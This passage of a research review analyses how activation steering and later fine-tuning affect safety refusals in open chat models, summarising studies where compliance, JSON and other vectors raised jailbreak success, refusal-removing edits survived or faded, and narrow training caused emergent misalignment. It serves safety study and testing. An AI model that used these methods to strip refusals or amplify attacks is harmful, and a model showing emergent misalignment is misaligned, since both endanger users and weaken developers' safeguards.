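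P(answer) = P(first k tokens) × P(the rest, given the first k tokens)

If safety training mainly taught the model to open with a refusal such as "I'm sorry", little else prevents a harmful answer when the opening changes. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time and gives a harmful answer in 60% of the other cases. Its attack success rate (ASR) is 0.02 × 0.6, or 1.2%. If steering cuts refusal openings to 50%, the ASR rises to 30%, even though the model continues from each kind of opening as it did before.

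Stickland and colleagues found that prefilling (supplying the opening words of a harmful answer) worked far more often against Llama 2 7B Chat than jailbreak prompts did, which fits this account.

This would explain how a formatting vector can affect safety. A JSON object starts with a brace and a refusal usually starts with an apology, so a vector that favours the brace makes the apology less likely. This explanation is compatible with the threshold picture, because a lower score inside the model could make a refusal opening less likely.

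### Steering for compliance and for JSON

Xiong and colleagues tested a compliance vector and a JSON vector on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. They built the compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusing and a complying reply. They built the JSON vector by comparing 400 requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, and set its strength so that each activation reached the level typical of requests for JSON.

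Both vectors had their intended effects. Compliance steering cut refusals of harmless requests from 9% to 6% in Llama-2, from 2% to 0% in Llama-3 and from 18% to 1% in Gemma. JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON outputs by 6 to 13 percentage points.

They then sent the models 400 undisguised harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Compliance steering raised Llama-3's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%, and JSON steering raised Llama-2's from 0% to 11.5%. An appendix gives 4% and 36% for what seems to be the same Llama-3 comparison, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the increase is far larger than the discrepancy.

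The compliance result is the less surprising of the two. The data were harmless, but the vector is a refusal direction with its sign reversed, so it reduces justified refusals as well as needless ones. A variant that Xiong and colleagues built partly from refusals of harmful requests avoided most of the damage. They also chose the steering strength by looking for few refusals of harmful questions without a loss of answer quality. A developer who tuned on harmless questions alone might have stopped at a lower strength, especially with Llama-3, which refused only 2% of them before steering.

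JSON steering is better evidence of an accidental effect, because the two sets of prompts differed only in a formatting instruction.

The size of the effect also depends on who counts the refusals. Xiong and colleagues used two automatic classifiers on harmful questions from another benchmark, SorryBench:

| Model | Refusals, first classifier: original | Compliance steering | JSON steering | Refusals, second classifier: original | Compliance steering |
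|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 85% | 79% | 75% | 90% | 83% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25% | 11% | 23% | 86% | 30% |
| Gemma-7B | 85% | 53% | 70% | 90% | 68% |

The unsteered Llama-3 refused either 25% or 86% of the questions, depending on the classifier. Compliance steering reduced refusals in all three models under every classifier.

### Steering combined with an attack

Xiong and colleagues also ran automated attacks, in which a program keeps rewriting a harmful request based on the model's answers. The attacker could not see or change the steering. The strongest attack succeeded 77% of the time on the original Llama-2, 88.75% with JSON steering, and 95% with compliance steering. For Llama-3, compliance steering raised the success rate from 73% to 93%.

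JSON steering added about 12 percentage points to Llama-2's attack success rate with or without the attack, so by that measure it was not the force multiplier for attacks that they call it. But it removed a larger share of the remaining refusals when combined with the attack. The attack alone left 23% of requests unanswered, and steering removed half of those. For direct requests, it removed only about a ninth of the refusals. The threshold picture predicts this pattern, because an attack that fails may still bring a request close to the threshold, where a small shift is enough to make the model answer.

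Two weaker attacks, tested only on Llama-2 with 50 requests each, also succeeded more often with steering. Compliance steering raised their success rates from 10% to 20% and from 20% to 34%. With JSON steering, the rates were 14% and 26%, only two and three more successes than without steering, which could be chance.

### Evidence from inside the model

To test the idea about opening words, Xiong and colleagues collected 125 harmful answers written by another model. They ran the original and steered versions of Llama-3 and Gemma over this text and, for each model, computed the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token predictions at each position. The divergence with both vectors was largest in the first few tokens, especially on harmful requests, then fell quickly and levelled off.

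This matches the account's prediction, but it isn't conclusive. Both versions were given the same harmful answer, and its first few words were strong evidence of what came next, so their predictions would probably have converged even if the account were wrong. A better test would steer only the opening tokens in one condition and only the later ones in another.

Their evidence for the threshold is weaker. A linear classifier could separate harmful from harmless prompts with high accuracy throughout Llama-3, which supports the existence of a direction like w. To show that steering moves prompts across the boundary, however, they used t-SNE, which flattens high-dimensional data into two dimensions. They drew a straight line between the harmful and harmless prompts at layer 30. Under compliance steering, 60.8% of harmful prompts landed on the harmless side, and under JSON steering, 58.2% did.

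t-SNE tries to keep near neighbours together and distorts larger distances, so a line in the picture doesn't correspond to any particular boundary in the model. Xiong and colleagues themselves call the line illustrative. The percentages also match the behaviour poorly. They are nearly equal for the two vectors, yet on SorryBench the first classifier found that compliance steering cut Llama-3's refusals by 14 points and JSON steering by only 2. Computing α(w·v) in the full activation space would be more informative.

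### Does overlap with the refusal direction predict the damage?

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring that quantity in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who steered models toward truthfulness. They tested six chat models: Llama-2 7B, Gemma 7B, and Qwen2.5 at 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For each model they built vectors for nine behaviours other than refusal, including sycophancy, openness, corrigibility and survival instinct. They then steered at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured ASR on 100 harmful requests.

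On direct requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate (ASR) by less than 15 percentage points. The changes were much larger when the request included one of two simple attack templates, one that dictates how the answer must open and one that restricts its wording. With a template, steering raised the ASR by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the behaviour. Scores on two tests of general ability, MMLU and a trivia benchmark, mostly moved by less than 5 points, so a developer who checked only those scores could easily miss the change in safety.

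A behaviour's name did not reliably predict how steering toward it would change the attack success rate (ASR). Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally raised the ASR, as one might expect, but steering toward coordination with other AIs or opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered it.

The angle between a vector and the refusal direction was a much better predictor. Li and colleagues measured it by cosine similarity, which is negative when a vector points away from refusal. Multiplying the cosine by the lengths of both vectors gives w·v in the threshold formula. For each model, Li and colleagues compared its vectors' cosines with how fast ASR rose as they increased the steering strength.

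| Model | Correlation, direct requests | Slope | Correlation, dictated opening | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | −0.82 | −22 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Llama 7B | −0.95 | −18 | −0.93 | −37 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.92 | −52 | −0.93 | −82 |
| Qwen 7B | −0.96 | −27 | −0.92 | −125 |
| Qwen 14B | −0.78 | −20 | −0.95 | −181 |
| Qwen 32B | −0.92 | −29 | −0.94 | −193 |

A vector's angle to the refusal direction mattered more in some models than in others. When the attack dictated the opening of the response, moving a vector's cosine 0.1 further from refusal added about 19 percentage points of attack success rate per unit of steering strength in Qwen 32B, but only about 4 in Llama 7B. Each correlation is based on only nine vectors, but it is strong in every case except Qwen 3B under this attack.

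Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap. Within the Qwen family, the slopes steepen with model size under both attack templates but hardly change with size on direct requests, so the trend may have more to do with how larger models respond to the attacks. A steering strength of 1 also may not push every model equally hard.

To test whether the overlap causes the damage or only correlates with it, Li and colleagues subtracted the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction and steered again. The average change in ASR shrank by 11% to 25%, depending on the model, so the overlap contributes, but most of the effect remained. They suggest that refusal has more dimensions than the one they removed, or that later layers rebuild what they took out. The first explanation fits with *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, which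 reports better results from removing a direction found by optimisation.

Other work also indicates that overlap with one refusal direction doesn't fully explain why steering weakens refusal. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that steering in random directions raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and request. They also steered with interpretable features, which are directions that correspond to recognisable concepts. The features that weakened refusal had almost no cosine similarity with the refusal direction. Refusal seems to depend on a fairly delicate computation in the early and middle layers, which strong enough steering can disrupt in many different directions.

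### Steering against over-refusal

Reducing false refusals is one of the more useful applications of steering, but it means changing behaviour closely related to the refusal of harmful requests, which safety training is meant to protect. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five steering methods for this purpose on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In their main experiments, they specified what each method should preserve, for instance by including refusals of harmful requests among the examples to steer toward. They also chose the steering strength to keep a wide gap between the models' compliance with harmless and harmful requests.

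The table shows results before and after difference-of-means steering. The first column covers harmless questions that sound dangerous. The other two cover the safety of answers to harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak prompt before the request.

| Model | Harmless questions answered | Safe answers, direct requests | Safe answers, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
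| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Resistance to jailbreak prompts fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 percentage points. Gemma's fell by 16 points, even though the model appeared to become slightly safer on direct requests. The paper's text gives some of these drops in relative terms, so its "55%" for Llama 3.1 8B is a fall of 30 points from a baseline of 55%.

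One of the less damaging methods removes from the over-refusal direction whatever it shares with the direction for justified refusal. It lost 9 to 12 points in three of the models, but 25 in Llama 3.1 8B. Leaving out the explicit instruction to preserve refusal gave similar results overall, which suggests that protecting refusal of ordinary harmful requests does little to protect refusal under attack.

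Goyal and Daumé's explanation is that, in Qwen's activations, harmful requests preceded by a jailbreak prompt sit much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones do. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region will therefore also affect the disguised ones. This evidence also comes from a two-dimensional plot, but the plot uses principal component analysis, which is linear and so easier to interpret than t-SNE. In the threshold picture, the jailbreak has already removed most of the margin, and the examples of plain harmful requests don't restore it.

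### Vectors taken from a misaligned model

A steering vector can also cause unwanted behaviour because of how it was made. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, reported that a steering vector optimised on a single example could have a similar effect.

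Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned six models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code. For each model, they averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original versions' activations on the same prompts, then steered the original by adding this average to its activations. On the StrongREJECT benchmark of harmful requests, a judge rated at most 2.9% of each original model's answers both harmful and coherent, compared with 0.6% to 21.7% for the fine-tuned models and 11.2% to 57.5% for the steered models. Steering had a larger effect than fine-tuning in all six models.

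Steering may have had a stronger effect than the fine-tuning it copied because Cao and colleagues multiplied the average difference by 3, and because averaging over prompts removes much of what is specific to code. The fine-tuned models' harmful answers often contained stray code, and the steered models' answers usually contained less.

In tests on Qwen3.5-27B, Cao and colleagues produced harmful answers by steering only the prompt and the next three decoding steps, using vectors from insecure code and several kinds of bad advice. This gives some support to the idea that the opening of an answer matters most, although they didn't compare it with steering later tokens.

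However, the benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so they mainly measure lost refusal. Emergent misalignment usually refers to something broader, such as hostile answers to innocent questions, and a model can show it while still refusing harmful requests. The experiments show that a vector from a narrow task can weaken refusal in many unrelated areas, but they are weaker evidence that the vector changes the model's character more generally.

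These vectors also differ from the others in this section because they come from models fine-tuned on bad data. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code produced no comparable increase.

### When steering leaves safety intact or improves it

The secure-code result is one of several in which steering did little harm. In the audit by Li and colleagues, most vectors had modest effects on direct requests, and those that pointed toward refusal made attacks less successful. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect, so a vector that weakens safety will often strengthen it when reversed.

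The extra safety comes with more refusals of harmless requests, as the threshold picture predicts. In the Qwen models, the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights sharply increased these false refusals, while a self-awareness vector that made attacks easier reduced them. The increase may have occurred because the examples used to build the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights contain hostile statements, which resemble the harmful prompts used to find the refusal direction.

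A low attack success rate (ASR) can mean that the model has stopped making sense. When Cao and colleagues increased the steering strength on Qwen3.5-27B, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% at a strength of 1 to 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to zero at 5, where only 4 of the 313 answers were coherent.

Side effects also vary between models. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models against hallucination, bias and other targets, and measured the effects on 17 datasets. They conclude that successful steering against hallucination generally has few side effects. Reasoning ability hardly changed, whatever the target. But steering Llama-3.1-8B against answers that contradict the supplied text left it partly jailbroken and more willing to endorse biased statements. This happened even with conditional steering, which applies the vector only to selected prompts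 to limit side effects.

Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the steered model itself before release, with automated attacks as well as direct requests, and repeating the tests whenever the vector, layers or strength change. A small set of harmful requests may not be enough, because Korznikov and colleagues found that a feature's effect on one category of request poorly predicted its effect on others.

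## Does later fine-tuning undo a steering edit?

Further training can bring back the behaviour that a steering edit removed, even though the edit stays almost intact in the weights. Most of the evidence comes from Glass and colleagues, who embedded edits in five open-weight chat models, trained the models further on ordinary data, and measured the behaviour and the weights.

The question matters most to developers who release open weights, because many of the people who download an edited model will fine-tune it.

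### Two edits and two kinds of training

Glass and colleagues used five models: three versions of Llama, plus Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B. They tested the brevity edit described earlier and a second edit that cut the average refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 90% to 6%. They then trained each edited model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in one run and RLHF in another, for 20 runs in total.

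For SFT, Glass and colleagues trained the models once on each of 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a large collection of instructions with answers written by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They estimate that about 0.1% of the answers are refusals, so roughly 260 examples opposed the refusal edit. They wanted some such examples because data unrelated to refusal would hardly test the edit.

For RLHF, Glass and colleagues used PPO with prompts from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about which answers are more helpful or harmless. An existing reward model scored the models' own answers, so the models never saw the refusals in the dataset but got low scores for harmful answers. According to Glass and colleagues, neither dataset contained many examples that directly opposed brevity.

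All the runs updated every weight. Glass and colleagues consider this the worst case for an edit, because LoRA is more limited in how it can disturb the edit. They did not test LoRA, although it is more common in practice.

### How much of each effect survived?

Preservation is the fraction of the edit's effect that remains after training. For refusal it is:

preservation = (R_original − R_trained) / (R_original − R_edited)

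Here R is the refusal rate of the original model, of the edited model, and of the edited model after training. Llama-3.1-8B refused 96% of the harmful requests originally, 1% after the edit and 51% after SFT, so:

(0.96 − 0.51) / (0.96 − 0.01) = 0.45 / 0.95 = 0.47

SFT therefore left a little under half of the effect. A value of 1 means all of the effect remains, and 0 means the model is back to its original behaviour. The value exceeds 1 if training strengthens the effect, and falls below 0 if training moves the model past its original behaviour.

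| Model | Refusal, original | Edited | Edited, then SFT | Preservation, SFT | Edited, then RLHF | Preservation, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 0.38 | 8% | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 0.47 | 1% | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 0.56 | 3% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 0.15 | 14% | 0.98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | −0.04 | 10% | 0.89 |
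| Mean | 90% | 6% | 61% | 0.31 | 7% | 0.98 |

On average, the refusal edit kept 31% of its effect after SFT and 98% after RLHF. After SFT, Llama-3-8B kept more than half of the effect, while SOLAR refused as often as it had before the edit.

The choice of test prompts doesn't explain this spread. The 95% confidence interval for preservation is 0.46 to 0.66 for Llama-3-8B and 0.08 to 0.23 for Qwen. Variation between training runs is harder to judge because Glass and colleagues repeated only one condition, Qwen with the refusal edit followed by RLHF. Its refusal rate ranged from 13% to 16% over five runs. They didn't repeat any of the SFT runs, where behaviour changed much more.

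For brevity, they applied the same formula to the average length of answers to 300 prompts, in tokens.

| Model | Length, original | Edited | Edited, then SFT | Preservation, SFT | Edited, then RLHF | Preservation, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 | 54.6 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 | 77.4 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 | 75.1 | 1.02 |
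| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 | 15.3 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 | 74.5 | 0.96 |
| Mean | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 0.73 | 59.4 | 1.03 |

On average, the models kept 73% of the brevity effect after SFT and 103% after RLHF. No model was close to the SFT average. The three Llama models kept at least 100% of the effect, Qwen kept 29% and SOLAR kept none.

Qwen's low figure results partly from how preservation is calculated. Its answers were already short before the edit, so the edit removed only 13.7 tokens, and SFT added back 9.7. The same 9.7 tokens would have lowered preservation in Llama-3.1-8B by only 0.11. SOLAR's reversal is harder to attribute to the calculation, because its average answer grew by 56 tokens.

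### What did the same training do to unedited models?

Preservation compares a trained model with the original, so it reflects both how much the edit has faded and anything else the training changed. To separate the two, Glass and colleagues also trained the five models without any edit.

SFT raised the average refusal rate of the unedited models only slightly, from 90% to 94%. Four of them already refused at least 96% of harmful requests, so they had little room to rise. SOLAR's refusal rate started lower and rose from 60% to 79%. This suggests that the SFT data encouraged refusal whether or not a model had the edit.

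After the same SFT, the edited SOLAR refused 62% of harmful requests and the unedited one refused 79%, so the edit still had some effect. The gap shrank from 56 points before training to 17 after, so about 30% of it remained, even though SOLAR's preservation score is slightly negative. Comparing all five models this way raises average preservation from 31% to 38%, but most of the edits' effect still disappeared.

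The brevity edit clearly survived RLHF, but the 103% figure overstates its effect because it includes some shortening that RLHF would have caused anyway. RLHF shortened the unedited models' answers from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens on average, and from 169.8 to 131.3 in Llama-3.1-8B. The average gap between edited and unedited models therefore shrank from 47.1 to 36.5 tokens.

Both 8-billion-parameter Llama models gave even shorter answers after SFT than after the edit alone, so the SFT data may have encouraged short answers in these models. Glass and colleagues don't report answer lengths for unedited models after SFT, so it's unclear how much of the brevity still came from the edit.

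### The edit stayed in the weights

To test whether refusal returned because SFT had reversed the edit, Glass and colleagues measured how far training had moved the weights back toward their original values.

For an input z, a weight matrix W adds Wz to the residual stream, and the component of Wz along a steering direction d is (dᵀW)z. The row of numbers p = dᵀW determines how strongly each part of the input contributes to the behaviour, and Glass and colleagues call it the weight pattern along d. Vector recovery measures how far the length of this pattern has returned to its original value:

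vector recovery = (‖p_trained‖ − ‖p_edited‖) / (‖p_original‖ − ‖p_edited‖)

It is 0 if the length hasn't moved back at all and 1 if it has returned completely. But a pattern can regain its length while pointing somewhere else, so a second measure checks the direction of the change. If E is the change that the edit made to the weights and U is the change that training made afterwards, then:

reversal fraction = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

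⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in U and E. The fraction is 1 if training exactly cancels the edit and 0 if training moves the weights at right angles to the edit.

Suppose the original brevity pattern is (3, 4), which has length 5, and an edit doubles it to (6, 8). Undoing the edit requires a change of (−3, −4). If training adds (−0.3, −0.4), the pattern becomes (5.7, 7.6) and its length falls from 10 to 9.5, so both measures equal 0.1. If training instead adds (−0.4, 0.3), a change of the same size but at right angles to the edit, the pattern becomes (5.6, 8.3). Its length is still about 10, and both measures are close to zero.

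In the experiments, vector recovery averaged 0.004 and never reached 0.02. The reversal fraction averaged 0.09% and was at most 0.79%. Even the refusal edit after SFT, which lost 69% of its effect on behaviour, had an average vector recovery of only 0.010.

Training did change the weights along the steering direction, by an average of 1.21% of the size of the original pattern, compared with 0.55% along random directions. But the change barely aligned with the original pattern. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.071 in the six runs where Glass and colleagues report the angle, which are those with the refusal edit in the Llama models.

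Low vector recovery was close to guaranteed under these training settings because the training changed the weights so little. Even if the whole 1.21% change had directly opposed the edit, it would have reversed only 1.21% of an edit as large as the original pattern. The angle is therefore more informative than vector recovery. Glass and colleagues also found no significant correlation between vector recovery and behavioural recovery (r = 0.23 over 20 runs), but this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, since vector recovery hardly varied.

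### How can behaviour return without reversing the edit?

A change at right angles to the original pattern can still have a large effect on particular inputs. In the example above, the input z = (2, −1) has a brevity component of 2 with the original pattern (3, 4) and 4 with the edited pattern (6, 8). The right-angled change makes the pattern (5.6, 8.3) and lowers the component to 2.9, removing more than half of the edit's effect on this input. The change that pointed straight back, (−0.3, −0.4), would have lowered the component only to 3.8.

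Training could in principle restore the refusal component in the same way, on harmful requests while barely affecting other inputs. The real changes were much smaller than in the example, so to do this they would have to line up closely with what the model computes for harmful requests. Measuring the refusal component in the retrained models' activations would test this, but Glass and colleagues measured only the weights.

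Refusal could also return along a different direction, because several directions contribute to it and the edit targets only one. Or training could adjust weights that the study didn't measure, such as the query, key and value matrices that determine what each attention module reads. Glass and colleagues conclude that refusal returns through a path that bypasses the edit. They suggest that this path may reuse circuits the models already have for refusing, but they didn't trace it.

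The closest case in which researchers partly traced such a route involves emergent misalignment. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice, and the model then gave misaligned answers to 40% of test prompts unrelated to finance. They found 20 features at layer 20 that could cause or suppress this behaviour, and repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for strengthening them. With a strong penalty, the misalignment rate was 2.8% after one pass through the data, though 12% of answers were incoherent. When they kept training, the misalignment gradually returned.

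They used three tests to look for the route:

- They froze every layer after layer 20. The misalignment still returned, so it didn't depend on changes to the later layers.
- They replaced the retrained model's layer-20 activations with the original model's as it wrote each token. The misalignment disappeared, so the signal for it was already present by that layer.
- They searched layer 20 again and found new features that could steer the behaviour. Penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower.

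Training had therefore found other directions at the same layer. This makes Glass and colleagues' explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used a penalty during training instead of an edit beforehand. All of their training examples rewarded bad advice, whereas only about one in a thousand of the SFT examples opposed the refusal edit.

*Feature Drift* (2026) also supports the idea that training reuses what a model already has. It reports that some features of a base model come to respond to harmful instructions in the chat version and help produce refusal. Fine-tuning an edited model might restore refusal in a similar way, by linking it to features the edit didn't change.

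Retraining can also restore the original mechanism rather than build a new one. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), researchers damaged a model's ability to do a simple number-comparison task, then retrained it on the original data. After three passes over that data, the original mechanism had re-formed, including an attention head that had dropped out of it. The retraining data consisted entirely of the damaged task, so there was much more pressure to rebuild the mechanism than in ordinary fine-tuning.

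### Why were so few refusals enough?

About 0.1% of the SFT data, or about 260 examples, brought the average refusal rate back from 6% to 61%. Other work suggests that a few hundred refusals can have a large effect on a model. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), versions of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned with 256 safety examples complied with only 2% to 6% of harmful prompts.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) needed even less data to reverse harmful fine-tuning. They fine-tuned chat models on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, then trained them for ten passes on one example of a refusal. The harmful training raised the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama 3.1 8B from 1.5% to 95.5%, and the refusal training lowered it to zero. The ASR of Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 12.1% to 98.8%, then fell to 10.0%.

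They explain this by looking at gradients, which determine how training on an example would change the weights. In the four models tested, just 20 directions accounted for 86% to 95% of the squared size of the gradient for a refusal. These directions are also similar from one refusal to the next. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gradient from one general refusal overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94 with the average gradient from 256 of them. If refusals all push the weights in much the same way, their effects add up, while the rest of the data pulls in many directions.

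This could explain the SFT result, but the conditions were quite different. Zhang and colleagues used an algorithm to select an effective example and trained on it alone. In OpenOrca, only about one example in a thousand was a refusal, so about a quarter of 256-example batches would contain one. The damage in their study also came from harmful fine-tuning, which may be easier to reverse by training than a direct edit to the weights.

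It is unclear whether the number of refusals or their share of the data matters more. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites evidence that a share of around 5% is often enough to make a model answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely. In early trials with a one-billion-parameter model, *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) also suggested that the composition of the data matters more than the amount of any one part. Glass and colleagues used one SFT dataset and never varied the number or share of refusals. The 0.1% figure is also their estimate.

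Glass and colleagues did not run the simplest test, which is to delete the 260 or so refusals and repeat the SFT. If refusal then stayed low, that would confirm that those examples had brought it back. They instead infer this by comparing refusal with brevity, which survived better on average and which little in the data opposed. But SOLAR lost its brevity completely on the same data. Either the data pushed toward long answers more than they thought, or SFT can undo an edit even when little in the data opposes it.

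### Why did RLHF leave the edits in place?

One likely reason is that SFT and PPO train the model on different answers. SFT shows the model a refusal and makes it more probable, even if the model was very unlikely to write it. PPO can only reinforce answers that the model writes itself, and an edited model hardly ever refuses. This explanation is an inference, because Glass and colleagues didn't record how often the models refused during RLHF.

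PPO may have had very few refusals to learn from. About 420 steps with 256 answers each make about 107,520 answers. If 0.1% of the prompts were harmful, about 108 of those answers responded to harmful prompts. The edited Llama-3.1-8B started out refusing 1% of the time, so at that rate it would have written about one refusal in the whole run. Harmful prompts were probably more common, since part of hh-rlhf concerns harmlessness. But even if 5% of the prompts were harmful, the same rate would have produced only about 54 refusals.

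Experiments on much smaller models show how reinforcement learning can miss a rare action. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained models on a puzzle in which the usual tool sometimes stops working and the model should switch to another. When the original training data showed the switch in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned it. Reinforcement learning made switching rarer because it kept rewarding the usual tool. With four to eight times as much training at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch.

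Theoretical work is consistent with this. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a simplified language model that is rewarded only for a fully correct answer. The number of scored answers the model needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/α, where α is the initial probability of the correct answer. A behaviour that starts at a probability of 1% would need about 50 times as many scored answers as one that starts at 50%.

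PPO with a reward model has an advantage over both of these setups because it gets a graded score for every answer. A low score makes a harmful answer less likely even if the model never writes a refusal. But the score doesn't indicate what should replace that answer, and the replacement may also be harmful.

After the edit, Qwen refused 12% of prompts and SOLAR refused 4%, but RLHF raised Qwen's rate by two percentage points and SOLAR's by six. If the rarity of refusals were the whole explanation, the models that still refused most often should have recovered most. With only 100 test prompts, though, these differences are too small to be strong evidence against that explanation.

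Reinforcement learning may also preserve an edit because it tends to change a model less. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use. When both methods did equally well on the new task, the model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier abilities than the one trained with SFT, and its answers stayed closer to the starting model's, as measured by KL divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that SFT causes more forgetting. Glass and colleagues started from the edited model, so staying close to it would mean keeping the edit's effect.

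RLHF may have restored less refusal than SFT simply because it was gentler. Its learning rate was a tenth of the one used for SFT, and it ran for about 420 steps instead of 1,024. In the models with the refusal edit, the change along the refusal direction was 2.13% of the original pattern after SFT and 0.71% after RLHF. RLHF did have some effect, since it shortened the unedited models' answers, but a longer or stronger run might have restored more refusal. The datasets also differed. Glass and colleagues therefore warn against treating the gap as a general difference between SFT and RLHF.

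Other preference-based methods can restore safety. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compared six fine-tuning methods on four models and found DPO the most effective at realigning models that had become unsafe, though it made them somewhat less useful. DPO trains on answers from a dataset, so unlike PPO, it can show a model a refusal that the model would never write. However, *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reported negative results with DPO and made its model safer by SFT on refusals.

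### Would an edit that makes a model safer survive?

The refusal edit made the models less safe, so SFT made them safer when it undid the edit's effect. Glass and colleagues didn't test whether SFT also undoes edits that make models safer, which a developer who embeds steering to improve safety would want to know.

*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) describes a steering edit that adds a small change to a model's output matrices, so that an average input pushes the activations toward refusal. It reports more refusals of harmful prompts, with compliance on harmless ones remaining high. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes repairing models that have lost refusals through fine-tuning by writing the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights. Because this edit is made after the fine-tuning, that fine-tuning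 can't undo it, though further training might.

If fine-tuning weakens an edit because the training data opposes it, how well a safety edit lasts should depend on what the next user trains on. Data with some refusals, such as OpenOrca, might support the edit, while data in which the assistant always complies would oppose it, even if all the requests are harmless.

Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken ordinary safety training. The attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.5% to 7.6% after fine-tuning on maths problems, to 18.5% after database queries and to 30.9% after dialogue summaries. By contrast, refusal rose slightly in the unedited models that Glass and colleagues trained on OpenOrca. The two groups used different tests and training settings, but the contrast suggests that the hardest test for a safety edit would be narrow, harmless fine-tuning,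 which many users do.

Glass and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training. In SOLAR, more than 99% of the refusal edit was still in the weights after SFT, yet the model refused as often as it had before the edit, so checking the weights for the edit isn't enough. Glass and colleagues prefer inference-time steering where a developer can run a hook, because the developer can recompute the vector for the retrained model.

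## Does an old steering vector still work after the model is retrained?

An old steering vector usually keeps some of its effect on a retrained model, but results in direct tests have ranged from nearly the full effect to the opposite of the intended effect. Fine-tuning can't alter a vector that a developer stores outside the weights and adds at inference time, but it does change the model's activations, and the developer built the vector from the old activations.

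### Rotation, layer and scale

Retraining can make a steering vector out of date by rotating the direction that carries the behaviour. If the old and new directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7, a push of length 1 along the old direction moves the activation by 0.7 along the new one. It also moves the activation by about 0.71 (√(1 − 0.7²)) perpendicular to the new direction, which may do nothing or may disturb something unrelated. Raising the strength to 1.43 restores the full push along the new direction, but also increases the perpendicular push to 1.02.

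The behaviour can also move to a different layer. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched for the layer with the most effective refusal direction in two chat models, then repeated the search in versions fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. In Llama 2 7B, the best layer moved from 14 to 13 or 12. In Gemma 2 9B, it moved from 31 to 21 after medical training and stayed at 31 after financial training. A shift of one or two layers may only mean that neighbouring layers scored about equally, but that explanation is less likely for a shift of ten.

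Finally, the activations can change size, which makes the old steering strength wrong. Suppose the activations for harmful and harmless requests differed by 10 along the refusal direction before retraining and differ by 5 after. Adding a steering vector of length 5 used to cover half the gap and now covers all of it, so the same strength might make the model refuse harmless requests.

### Moving vectors between related models

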